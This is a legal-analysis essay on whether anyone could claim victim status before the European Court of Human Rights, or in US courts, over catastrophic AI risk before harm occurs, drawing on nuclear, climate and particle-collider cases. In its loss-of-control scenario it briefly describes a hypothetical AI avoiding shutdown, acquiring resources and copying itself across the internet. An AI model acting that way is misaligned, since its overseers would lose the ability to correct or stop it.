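# Who could be a victim of catastrophic AI risk before any harm occurs

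## What a court asks of someone who has not yet been harmed

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty among 46 European states. Anyone who believes that one of those states has violated their rights under it can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, after first trying the national courts. Article 2 protects the right to life, and complaints under it often come from the family of someone who has died. In a pre-harm claim, the claimant is still unhurt and wants protection rather than compensation.

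Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass death from an AI-enabled biological attack or cyberattack, or from AI systems that escape human control. Until such a disaster occurs, a person who thinks a state is doing too little about this risk can bring only a pre-harm claim. The Court accepts claims about future violations only in highly exceptional circumstances, so whether it accepts one depends largely on who brings it and what that person can show.

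### Why the defendant is the state

Only states are parties to the Convention, so nobody can bring a case against an AI company in the Strasbourg court. Companies also have no human rights duties of their own in international law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the United Nations' principles on business and human rights give companies a "responsibility to respect" those rights, but no legal obligation.

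Besides refraining from unlawful killing, a state must take appropriate steps to safeguard the lives of people within its jurisdiction. Lawyers call this duty to act a positive obligation. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which the Court's Registry prepares and which does not bind the judges, the state must provide a regulatory framework and, in some circumstances, also take preventive operational measures such as police protection. The obligation extends to any activity, public or private, in which life may be at stake. The Court has applied it to hospitals, trains, building sites and deep-sea diving.

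AI companies fit that description fairly easily. The Council of Europe's guidance on AI in *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter* extends states' positive obligations to threats from private entities beyond direct state control. It adds that states may have to assess and mitigate the risks of AI systems. The guidance is not case-law, but it anticipates that the Court will apply the Convention to AI-related cases.

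The claimant would ordinarily bring the case against the state in whose jurisdiction they live, even if the model comes from a laboratory in California. That state cannot supervise the laboratory, but it can regulate what companies sell on its territory and set security standards for computers in hospitals and power stations. For states that do host AI laboratories, Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, under which a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities that originate on its territory. That court applies a different treaty, so its opinion does not settle what the Convention requires.

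### Three scenarios

In a biological attack, a person or group intending to kill uses an AI model to help plan or carry out the release of a pathogen. The model might supply knowledge that the attackers lack, such as how to obtain or alter an agent, grow it in quantity and spread it. The complaint would be that the state let companies release such models without adequate testing or safeguards, or failed to control other steps, such as who can order synthetic DNA. If the disease passes from person to person, it may kill people who have no connection with the attacker or the original target.

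A cyberattack would kill less directly. Attackers would use AI systems to find and exploit software weaknesses faster, or in more places at once, than human teams could. People would then die because hospital equipment, the electricity supply, water treatment or ambulance dispatch stopped working. The state's alleged failure could concern the developers of the AI systems, or it could be a failure to require the operators of the attacked systems to secure them.

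Loss of control involves no human attacker. Druzin and colleagues divide the danger into a control problem, how people could keep control of a system more intelligent than they are, and an alignment problem, how to make a system's behaviour match what people intend. They draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that certain intermediate goals serve almost any final goal. Avoiding shutdown is one, because a system cannot complete its task once someone has switched it off, and acquiring resources is another. A sufficiently capable system might copy itself across the internet so that no single switch could turn it off. In the worst case, both problems go unsolved and nobody can stop a system that pursues harmful ends. At its limit this is an extinction-level risk, meaning that it would kill everyone if it happened.

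### When a state breaches its duty

Whether there is a human attacker matters in law, because the Court has developed separate case-law on violent crime and on dangerous activities.

The leading case on crime is *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). Under the test derived from it, as set out in the European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 2, a state breaches its duty if the authorities knew, or had reason to know, that someone else's crimes posed a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people, and failed to take measures within their powers that could reasonably have averted it. The Court interprets this duty so that it does not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, because human conduct is unpredictable and they must choose how to set priorities and use resources. The duty is one of means, not result, so a state that responds properly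 to a known risk does not breach Article 2 merely because someone dies. In *Kurt v Austria* (2021), the Court added that it will examine both how well the authorities assessed the risk and how they responded, and that it must judge them on what they knew at the time.

The government's knowledge of the danger may be the easiest element for an AI claimant to prove. Druzin and colleagues quote Oliver Dowden, then the United Kingdom's deputy prime minister, who told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After that statement, his government could hardly claim not to know of the general danger. But the statement doesn't show that it knew of an immediate danger, let alone one to an identified individual.

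The Court has loosened the requirement of an identified individual in some settings. It has recognised a duty to protect society at large against prisoners on leave and, in *Tagayeva and Others v Russia* (2017), in connection with a large-scale hostage-taking by terrorists. Perhaps the most useful precedent for the biological scenario is *Kotilainen and Others v Finland* (2020), in which the authorities had left a gun with a student who later killed people at a school. His internet posts contained no specific threat but cast doubt on his fitness to possess a firearm. The Court stressed the high inherent risk of firearms and held that the state had to adopt and rigorously apply safeguards against their misuse. A claimant could similarly argue that an AI model that helps its user make a pathogen is a dangerous instrument in private hands, and that nobody can name the victims in advance. The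 comparison is limited because the killings in *Kotilainen* had already happened.

The Court looks mainly at how the state regulates dangerous activities. Rules must govern the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity, and must require those who run it to protect the people it could kill. The Court gives particular weight to the public's right to information. If a state authorises a dangerous activity, its rules and controls must reduce the risk to a reasonable minimum, but the state is largely free to choose how. These cases fit the loss-of-control scenario better than *Osman* does because they apply even when no criminal is involved. The Court has treated industrial activities as dangerous by their very nature, and a claimant would have to persuade it that training or deploying a highly capable AI system is too.

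The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, sets a wider standard. General Comment 36, its published interpretation of the right to life, requires states to act with due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations that can result in loss of life". A state may violate the right even if nobody dies. Unlike *Osman*, this standard does not require the threat to be immediate or the person in danger to be identified. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. Considering a distant threat does not amount to finding a state in breach over it. The Strasbourg Court also applies a different treaty and has no obligation to adopt the Committee's wording.

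### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues prefer the wider formula and use it to argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI as a threat to human existence. They start from the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law and argue that the right to life now incorporates it.

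The argument is that the state's duty to protect life covers threats that do not come from a human being, since the Strasbourg Court has applied it to natural disasters, and threats that come from private enterprise rather than the state. Nor does the threat have to be certain or imminent, on this argument. If the duty covered only real and immediate risks, human rights law would be of little use against grave but uncertain ones, and the Court itself insists that the Convention's safeguards be practical and effective. Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, is quoted comparing waiting until the last minute to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. The argument concludes that states must continually assess the risks of AI and maintain laws and institutions to control them, but it leaves open what form the regulation should take.

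Opponents of such regulation reply that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential danger is speculative. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues cite, would postpone regulation aimed at that danger until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. That is a respectable reason for a legislature to act, but it is less clear that a court could infer from it what the law already requires.

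The legal authorities also fall somewhat short of supporting the conclusion. General Comment 36 endorses precaution on environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development, and the paper itself extends this to AI. The paper also cites Strasbourg cases about a waste-collection site and a reservoir, which it describes as dangers that had yet to materialise. But in the reservoir case, *Kolyadenko and Others v Russia* (2012), the applicants had lived through the disaster and complained afterwards. Such a judgment supports the view that a state must regulate before anything goes wrong, but does not show that anyone can sue at that stage.

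Druzin and colleagues put some weight on litigation, with climate litigation as their model. They argue that one attraction of human rights law is that it has tribunals that can already hear complaints, whereas in other areas of international law it might be hard to find a court with jurisdiction. But they do not identify a claimant in their discussion of human rights law. They refer to "litigants" and "concerned actors", and they mention the requirement that a complainant prove a direct connection between the dangerous activity and the violation as part of the restrictive approach they want to replace. In 2025, they wrote that the international human rights system "has yet to grapple" with AI as an existential risk. A tribunal that did so would have to decide who may complain as well as what the state owes.

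### Who may bring the complaint

Arguments about catastrophic risk often conflate whether a state has breached its duty with whether a particular person may ask the Court to rule on it. A government might be regulating AI with gross negligence even though no individual can meet the conditions for bringing a complaint, or the Court might agree to hear a claimant and then find that the government had done enough.

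Article 34 of the Convention allows individuals, groups and non-governmental organisations to apply to the European Court of Human Rights, but each must claim to be "the victim" of a violation. In its practical guide on admissibility, the Court concludes from this that it cannot hear an *actio popularis*, a complaint that someone brings in the public interest without being personally affected. The Court normally examines how a state's laws, or the lack of them, affected the applicant, rather than reviewing the laws in the abstract. However, it says it interprets "victim" without excessive formalism and in the light of present-day conditions, which leaves some room for a new kind of danger.

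A victim may be direct, indirect or potential. A direct victim is someone the alleged violation directly affects. Indirect victims are usually close relatives, who can complain under Article 2 when someone has died and the state may bear responsibility. Relatives can't bring such a complaint before a catastrophe because no one has died yet, and no relatives would survive an extinction-level one. That leaves potential victims, people who have not yet been harmed but whom the Court accepts because a violation is sufficiently likely to affect them personally.

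The European Court of Human Rights' digest *Article 34 Potential victims*, which the Registry last updated in February 2026, uses "potential victim" for two different situations. Some applicants complain of a general measure that already affects them, even though no official has yet applied it to them individually. A gay man could challenge a law against homosexual acts before being prosecuted, because he had to either change his conduct or risk prosecution. For some systems of secret surveillance, the Court has gone further and treated every user of a communications service as a potential victim, because nobody can prove that the state is listening and the fear of it inhibits everyone.

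The surveillance cases show that a person can be a victim even when millions of others are too, but an AI claimant would have difficulty relying on them. In *Casarini v Italy* (2024), the applicant complained that the authorities had failed to protect his data in a tax database from misuse, and the Court held that his situation was not comparable to secret surveillance. A complaint about unregulated AI is closer to Casarini's than to the surveillance complaints, because it also alleges a failure to protect people from misuse.

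The rule is stricter for applicants who fear that a violation will affect them in the future. In theory, the Court examines violations only after they have occurred, and it departs from this only in highly exceptional circumstances. The applicant must then produce "reasonable and convincing evidence", not just suspicion or conjecture, that a violation affecting him or her personally is likely.

The standard example is *Soering v United Kingdom* (1989), in which the applicant faced removal to a country where he risked inhuman treatment. The Court departed from its usual principle because the suffering would be serious and irreparable. Someone claiming to be a victim of AI risk would surely rely on that reasoning, because death is irreparable. But Soering could also point to a decision to send him in particular into danger. In *Burden v United Kingdom* (2008), two elderly sisters who lived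 together complained that the survivor would have to pay inheritance tax. Given their ages, their wills and the value of their property, there was a real risk that one of them would have to pay it before long.

Applicants without evidence of that sort have generally failed. In *A.M. and Others v Poland* (2023), a group of women challenged a ruling that reduced access to abortion. Some claimed to have medical conditions that made foetal malformation more likely, but supplied no medical evidence. Others were pregnant with no diagnosed abnormality, or were only planning a pregnancy. The Court found the consequences for them hypothetical, and too remote and abstract. The Court was no more lenient when applicants invoked the right to life in *Ada Rossi and Others v Italy* (2008), where people who depended on artificial feeding objected to a judgment that allowed another patient's father to discontinue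 hers. That judgment depended on her circumstances, and no authority would have had to follow it in their cases.

The line between these cases is not entirely clear. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the Polish applicants' argument that they were victims simply as women of child-bearing age. Yet in *Kosaitė-Čypienė and Others v Lithuania* (2019), it accepted a woman on that basis when she complained of restrictions on help with home births, although she was not pregnant when she applied. Membership of a group at risk is therefore sometimes enough, but it has not been enough for climate change. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Court rejected the complaints of four individual applicants but allowed their association to proceed.

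A claimant in an AI case might try to avoid the strict rule by arguing that the violation is already happening. If Article 2 requires a state to regulate a danger now, a state that fails to do so is in breach now, even if no one has died yet. The Registry's digest gives this argument some support, since it acknowledges that present and future effects may coexist and that the Court may apply the principles for each interchangeably. But the claimant would still need to show a sufficiently direct link between the state's failure and their own situation, because a present breach does not make everyone who objects to it a victim.

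The Court has held that victim status may be linked to the merits of a case, and under Article 2 the same facts can be relevant to both. It has examined complaints from people who had suffered no injury when it was persuaded that there was a serious threat to their lives. In *R.R. and Others v Hungary* (2012), the applicants complained about being excluded from a witness protection programme, and the danger that made their complaint admissible was also the danger the state had to protect them from. By contrast, a politician who complained that a newspaper article had put his life at risk did not persuade the Court.

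With AI, evidence that the authorities failed in their duties is less likely to also establish that the applicant is a victim. Test results showing that a model can help a novice produce a pathogen would be relevant to what the authorities should have known and whether their rules were adequate, but would not establish why the Court should hear this applicant rather than anyone else in the population.

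## Any member of the public

The simplest claimant is someone with no special connection to AI who argues that a catastrophe could kill them because it could kill anyone. People have made much the same argument about nuclear weapons and climate change. In the leading cases, human rights bodies refused to treat these people as victims, but for varying reasons, some of which an AI claimant could answer more easily than others.

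### Nuclear tests and nuclear missiles

In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume nuclear testing in the South Pacific. Nineteen residents of French Polynesia complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications to the European Court of Human Rights. Some had worked on Mururoa atoll, the main test site, and some had illnesses of uncertain cause, with symptoms such as paralysis and hair loss. They feared that the explosions would contaminate their surroundings and food, and might break the atoll apart.

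The Commission declared the complaint, *Tauira and Others v France*, inadmissible that December. According to the annotated translation by Kley-Struller (1997), *Noel Narvii Tauira und 18 Andere c. Frankreich*, the Commission held that applicants cannot simply point to the risks inherent in nuclear energy, since many human activities create risks. They must argue in detail that, because the authorities took inadequate precautions, harm is so probable that it amounts to a violation. The consequences must also not be too remote.

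The nineteen applicants had not shown that France had neglected any precaution. Nobody disputed that the risk of contamination had fallen sharply since France moved its tests underground in 1975, or that only one underground test had gone wrong, in 1979. Scientists disagreed about whether the atoll could break, and the Commission would not base victim status on a disputed hypothesis. The applicants who said they were ill had supplied no medical records. Those who had never worked on Mururoa lived more than 1,000 kilometres away and argued that they might eat contaminated migratory fish, but the Commission considered that possibility too remote.

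Kley-Struller attributes the outcome of *Tauira* to the applicants' evidence, which was largely general reports and magazine articles, and thinks the tests could in principle have violated the Convention. If he is right, *Tauira* does not rule out a complaint about a future disaster. But he says the applicants should have produced medical records built up over years, which would not help a healthy person who fears an AI catastrophe. Such a person would have little to submit except general reports.

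Applicants may also depend on the state for their evidence. The applicants in *Tauira* alleged that the authorities had refused them access to their medical files, but the Commission rejected this allegation too as unsupported. A later report on the French tests, which Verfassungsblog (2025) discusses, found systemic underestimation of the health risks of fallout and a lack of transparency about crucial information. People who worry about AI have a similar problem, because developers hold much of the relevant evidence.

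Two other residents of Tahiti took their complaint about the same tests to the UN Human Rights Committee and also failed. In *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), the Committee refused to hear the complaint because the applicants had not substantiated a "real threat" to their own right to life. It said it could not determine whether the tests made a catastrophic accident more likely, because this was highly controversial even among scientists. The Committee still repeated its earlier view that nuclear weapons are among the greatest threats to the right to life.

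Someone who sues over AI risk should expect the same difficulty with disputed science that opponents of the Large Hadron Collider faced in court. Researchers disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of an AI system. Because the claimant has to prove the risk, a claim will usually fail if the court declines to choose between experts.

The Dutch complaints about nuclear weapons involved far more people. In *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), 6,588 citizens objected to their government's agreement to station 48 American cruise missiles at a base near Woensdrecht. They argued that the base would become a target in a war and that merely exposing them to that risk violated their right to life. Workers finished preparing the base in November 1987, but the following month the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that led to the deployment being cancelled before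 any missiles arrived.

The Dutch government called the complaint an *actio popularis*. The UN Human Rights Committee disagreed, holding that any number of people may complain together provided that each of them is a victim. This helps anyone bringing a claim over AI risk, because the number of people in danger is not itself an objection. But the applicants had to show an existing or imminent violation "specific to each of them", and the Committee found that none had.

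The cancellation of the missiles cannot be the whole explanation. The applicants had also complained about other nuclear weapons already on Dutch territory, and the Committee rejected that part in the same sentence. It gave little reasoning, but said the complaints procedure was not designed for public debate about disarmament and weapons of mass destruction.

In *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), the applicants challenged the Dutch government's position that using nuclear weapons could sometimes be lawful, which they said put their lives at risk. The Dutch Supreme Court had already dismissed their case, partly because it saw no realistic threat that anyone would use the weapons. The applicants told the Committee that imminence could not mean the same thing for nuclear weapons as for other dangers. The Committee repeated the test from *E.W.* without responding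 to that argument and found no imminent prospect of a violation.

Someone bringing a claim over AI risk would want to make that unanswered argument. If a dangerous system could act within hours, or conceal what it was doing until nobody could stop it, there might never be a time when the danger was both imminent and still avoidable. The Committee might now take the argument more seriously, because it has since adopted General Comment 36, which sets a wider standard of reasonably foreseeable threats. In Strasbourg, the applicant would face the test that the Court devised for climate change.

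### The climate test for individuals

In 2016, more than 1,000 Swiss women of retirement age formed an association, KlimaSeniorinnen, to press for stronger climate policy. *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025) recounts how the association and four of its members, all aged 75 or over, went to court, arguing that heatwaves are particularly dangerous for older women. Deaths among elderly people in Switzerland had spiked in the hot summers of 2003 and 2015.

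The Swiss courts dismissed the case. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Federal Administrative Court found that women over 75 were not the only people affected by climate change, and that the applicants had not shown that it affected their rights differently from those of the general population. The Federal Supreme Court agreed that the four women were not sufficiently and directly affected.

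The European Court of Human Rights also refused to treat the four women as victims, and explained why its usual approach would not work. In other cases, it has allowed members of a broad class to complain if they have a legitimate personal interest in ending a situation. Because climate change puts everyone at some risk, that class "could cover virtually anybody". The Court worried that a generous rule would let people use the courts to change general policy and would upset the separation of powers. It also recognised that if the rule were too strict, people might have no recourse to the Court even when a government's obvious failures violated their rights.

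The solution was a special test, which applies to complaints that a state has failed to combat climate change. An individual must meet two conditions:

- They must have a "high intensity of exposure" to the adverse effects of climate change, meaning that the level and severity of the consequences for them, or of the risk of those consequences, is significant.
- There must be a "pressing need to ensure the applicant's individual protection", because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate.

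The Court described the threshold as "especially high". To apply it, the judges consider how probable and how distant the effects are, how serious and long-lasting they would be, and whether the risk is local or general. They also consider local conditions and the applicant's vulnerabilities.

The four women did not meet this threshold. Darian Pavli, a judge of the Court, writes in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026) that Switzerland had reasonable means of protection against heatwaves. Information campaigns and other practical measures had significantly reduced deaths from heat compared with the years before 2015, and each woman could have taken further precautions suited to her own health. Each was at risk, but she and the authorities could reduce that risk. Pavli lists cases against Italy, Germany, Austria and Norway in which the Court has since used similar arguments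 to refuse individuals.

### How much more exposed than the average

One way to see what the climate test means for an ordinary member of the public is to separate two measures of danger. Absolute exposure is a claimant's own probability of dying from a hazard. Relative exposure compares that probability with everyone else's:

relative exposure = claimant's probability of dying from the hazard ÷ average person's probability of dying from it

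Suppose the average resident of a country has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a heatwave in a given summer, and a woman of 80 has a 10 in 100,000 chance. Her absolute exposure is 10 in 100,000, and her relative exposure is 10. If she can reduce her own risk to 2 in 100,000 by keeping her home cool and following official warnings, her relative exposure falls to 2.

The Court does not calculate any such ratio, but in effect the applicant needs a relative exposure well above 1. The wording of the exposure condition could be read as absolute, since a 1 in 10 chance of dying is surely significant even if everyone else faces it too. But the Court adopted the condition to distinguish some people from the rest of the population, which it can do only if most people fail it. The Court had rejected a broader test because it "would not work as a limiting criterion". Pavli writes that individual standing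 is reserved for those facing "more than average" or unmanageable adversity. A relative exposure somewhat above 1 is not enough, since the four women belonged to a group at particular risk from heat and still failed.

An ordinary member of the public, with an average risk, has a relative exposure of exactly 1, however dangerous AI becomes. If the average person's probability of dying in an AI catastrophe rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, their absolute exposure would be 100,000 times greater, but their relative exposure would still be 1. For an extinction-level risk, relative exposure is 1 for everyone, so no claimant is better placed than any other. Under the climate test as it stands, a danger to everyone therefore seems to give nobody a claim, though whether a court should accept that result is a separate question.

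The claimant could reply that the European Court of Human Rights has never applied this test outside climate change, and that it should consider absolute exposure when the feared harm is death on an enormous scale. The Court's list of relevant factors does include probability and magnitude. But a claimant who relies on absolute exposure must prove how large the risk is, and climate applicants have much better evidence of that. The Court based its climate findings on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which neither Switzerland nor the other governments taking part in the case had challenged. There was also strong evidence that climate change was already causing illness and death. An AI claimant would be asking the Court to act on a probability that experts dispute, for a kind of event that has never happened. That is much closer to the position of the applicants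 in *Tauira*.

### When no precaution is possible

The condition that a person has a pressing need for protection looks more promising. A pensioner in a heatwave can stay somewhere cool, and the state can warn her in time. Nothing comparable would protect a person against an AI system that had escaped human control. Keeping supplies at home might help in a short power cut or the early weeks of a pandemic, but it would hardly protect anyone against a system that could defeat every government's attempts to stop it.

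An AI claimant has a better argument about adaptation than the four Swiss women did. Pavli expects future climate applicants to have a better chance if they can show that no viable adaptation measures currently exist, or that the available ones are insufficient or intolerably burdensome. Someone who fears loss of control over AI could argue that adaptation is impossible because only prevention would help, and only governments and AI companies can take preventive measures.

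However, an applicant must satisfy both of the Court's conditions. Applicants who can't take any precautions themselves have a greater need for protection, but they are no more exposed than anyone else, because nobody else can take precautions either. If the average person cannot reduce their risk, the ratio stays at 1.

The word "individual" is another obstacle. The state would protect the claimant from loss of control by regulating how companies train, test and release their systems, and those rules would protect the whole population in the same way. A government could therefore argue that the claimant needs general rather than individual protection. That argument is not conclusive, because cuts in greenhouse gas emissions also benefit everyone and the Court still devised a test that some individuals might pass. But an ordinary member of the public is not in the "frontline" circumstances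 of the applicants Pavli has in mind.

The government would also cite any AI legislation it has as evidence that reasonable measures already exist. The claimant would then have to show that those laws were inadequate, which is largely the same argument they would make to show that the state breached its duty. The Court can examine victim status together with the substance of a complaint, so this overlap would not by itself defeat the claim. Still, the absence of personal precautions would not be enough to satisfy even the condition it supports most.

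### A resident of Hawaii sues OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, tested a similar argument by suing OpenAI in federal court on 6 May 2025. Hunt asked the court to stop the company from offering its products in the state until it had adopted comprehensive safety measures. The amended complaint relied on public nuisance, product liability and negligent design, and a doctrine of Hawaiian law about protecting natural resources.

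*Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt's opinion article in Scientific American, cites the 2023 statement in which AI leaders compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hunt had spent two years trying unsuccessfully to persuade state legislators to regulate AI. The article describes the remedy as a pause rather than a permanent ban. One condition for ending the pause would be that OpenAI restore its promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research.

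OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), the company argued that Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury and that public nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product. It also argued that the case was a policy dispute, which courts could not resolve without weighing society's competing interests.

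In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii granted the motion on 17 September 2025 because Hunt lacked standing, the American counterpart of victim status. A plaintiff in a US federal court must have an injury in fact that is concrete, particularised and actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a ruling must be likely to remedy it. The court found problems with both the injury and the remedy.

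The judge found the alleged injuries too speculative. A future injury must be "certainly impending", and the judge italicised words in the complaint such as "could", "may" and "potential". The injuries were also not particular to Hunt, who had failed to show how AI would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. The Swiss court applied a similar test of relative exposure to the four women in 2018. The Constitution also requires a plaintiff to have a personal stake in the outcome, and Hunt's expertise in AI safety did not give him one.

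The District Court also doubted that the order Hunt wanted would achieve anything, since other companies with comparable systems could keep operating in Hawaii. Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court allowed a state to challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases. The judge distinguished that case because Congress had expressly authorised such challenges, whereas no statute gave Hunt a comparable right.

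The European Court of Human Rights is more generous about remedies. It rejected Switzerland's implicit argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter, and requires only that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". This reasoning may not apply to AI. Every country that cuts its emissions reduces the harm from climate change a little, but loss of control could result from a single AI system built in another country, and strict rules in the claimant's own state might then do nothing to reduce the danger. The claimant would need to name a measure that would make a difference, such as controls on the models that companies may deploy in the claimant's state.

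*Hunt* is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than it first appears, because the future harms that the judge quoted were mainly economic, cultural and political, including lost jobs, disruption to tourism and misuse of the Hawaiian language. The court did not have to decide how to treat a plaintiff with detailed evidence of a risk to their own life. Such a plaintiff would still find it very difficult to show a "certainly impending" injury, which is a stricter requirement than the Strasbourg one of reasonable and convincing evidence that a violation is likely.

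The case continued after the September order. The court allowed Hunt to amend every claim except the one about natural resources, because he could conceivably plead an imminent and personal injury. Hunt filed an amended complaint and again asked for a restraining order. On 9 October 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

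The District Court also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal court in California dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. The California court accepted that AI development might well raise grave concerns for society, but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

### Which AI disputes reach American judges

*Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) examines 559 US federal court opinions from 2006 to 2026 in which AI played a part in the dispute. The researchers found 727 opinions by searching a government database for relevant terms in the first ten pages, then removed 168 in which AI was not central. They developed their categories by reading samples of cases, used a language model to classify the rest, and checked a random sample by hand.

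Intellectual property was the largest category, at 29 per cent of the 469 cases with reported topics. Another 27 per cent concerned the use of AI in legal proceedings, 18 per cent concerned consumer protection, and 9 per cent concerned data protection. Only 8 per cent fell under "harmful conduct", which covers negligent or intentional conduct that causes distress or identifiable harm. The remaining cases concerned discrimination and competition.

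The researchers began with a list of policy problems that the legal scholar Ryan Calo had predicted AI would create. They found no litigation in one category, safety and certification, which covers how to establish that an AI system is safe enough to use. People have sued over AI safety, including in *Hunt* and *Cousart*. But a plaintiff who wants a court to stop an unsafe system has to frame the complaint as something the law already recognises, such as a defective product or a public nuisance, and the case would probably be counted under that heading.

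When Yu and colleagues compared the opinions with a public database of AI incidents, they found large gaps between documented harms and those that reached the courts. They conclude that the results depend less on where AI has caused harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise. The study is a limited guide to claims against governments, because companies were the defendants in 77 per cent of the cases for which it counts litigants, and public bodies in only 7 per cent. It also leaves out disputes that the parties settled or abandoned before a judge wrote an opinion. But the gap it identifies concerns harms that have already happened. Someone complaining of a catastrophe that has not happened has no incident to report, and must also persuade a court that a danger shared with the entire population is a personal injury.

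## Lawsuits to stop a feared end of the world: the Large Hadron Collider

Between 2008 and 2010, people in Strasbourg, Hawaii and Germany asked courts to stop or limit the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would destroy the Earth. They all lost. Only the German Constitutional Court explained in any depth what a person must show to claim protection from such a danger.

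### Black holes under Geneva

The Large Hadron Collider belongs to CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, which had 20 member states at the time of the lawsuits. It accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel and makes them collide. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), its proton beams would collide with seven times the energy of those in its nearest rival. Some theories of gravity predicted that such collisions could produce microscopic black holes. The claimants feared that these black holes would stay in the Earth and grow until they consumed it.

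Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate immediately, by a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. They added that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without harm. The comparison is imperfect, because black holes made by cosmic rays might pass through the Earth, while slower ones from the collider might stay. But very dense stars would have stopped even the fast ones, and those stars still exist. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, who reviewed the collider's safety for CERN, found no risk from black holes or the other hypothetical objects they considered.

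### The application in Strasbourg

In August 2008, a group that included the German biochemist Otto Rössler asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop CERN from starting the collider on 10 September. They requested an interim measure, an order that protects applicants while the Court considers their case. The Court generally grants these orders only when there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm.

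The Court refused the request before the end of the month. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the Court had yet to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life. Ashley Tan, writing for a law review, also reported that the complaint could continue under the rights to life and to family life. The Court does not appear to have published a judgment on it. When Johnson surveyed the litigation in late 2009, no collider lawsuit anywhere had produced an opinion on the merits.

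The Court gave no reasoned ruling, so its refusal is weak evidence of how it would treat someone bringing a claim over AI risk. It may have found the danger not credible, or it may have had a procedural objection. It did not hold that the applicants lacked victim status.

The episode shows why an interim measure matters so much when the feared harm is extinction. If Rössler had been right, a judgment in his favour several years later would have been useless. Someone who wanted to stop a company from training or releasing an AI system would have the same problem, unless the company could still withdraw the system after the judgment.

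### Speculative fear in the American courts

Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, had already tried to stop an earlier collider on Long Island. In March 2008 he and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued CERN and several US government bodies in a federal court in Hawaii. Besides black holes, they feared two kinds of runaway reaction that could convert or destroy the planet's matter. In court they argued mainly that the government had broken the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental impact of "major Federal actions".

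The US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) for lack of jurisdiction, because the American role in the collider was too small to be a major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10 per cent of the construction cost, and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. Cuniberti (2008), in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, pointed out that the ruling concerned only the limited powers of federal courts, and that a state court might have been able to hear the case.

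The government had also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing. According to Tan, its lawyers said at the hearing that Sancho had no injury personal to him, because the collider would have to destroy the entire world to affect him. Someone who sues over catastrophic AI risk should expect the same argument. The judge did not rule on standing, since she had already found that she lacked jurisdiction. She acknowledged that the debate concerned more than just physicists, but thought it belonged in the political process.

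Wagner appealed. A group of physicists that included two Nobel laureates opposed him, and the Atlantic Legal Foundation's (2009) summary of their brief repeats the government's point that the claim showed no particularised injury. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit agreed that Wagner had no standing, but for different reasons. It held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury in fact, which requires a credible threat of harm, and that Wagner had at most alleged that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences".

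The appeal judges added that Wagner would have failed even if his injury had been sufficient. The American government did not control CERN, so the government's failure to write an environmental report would not have caused the destruction of the Earth. The court also could not have prevented that destruction, because Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit and CERN was not a party.

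Neither court barred Wagner and Sancho from suing on the ground that everyone else was in equal danger. The Hawaii court did raise that objection against Hunt in 2025. A plaintiff with strong evidence of a threat to life could cite the Ninth Circuit's reference to a credible threat and argue that credibility is what matters. The citation would carry little weight because the judges marked their decision as non-precedential.

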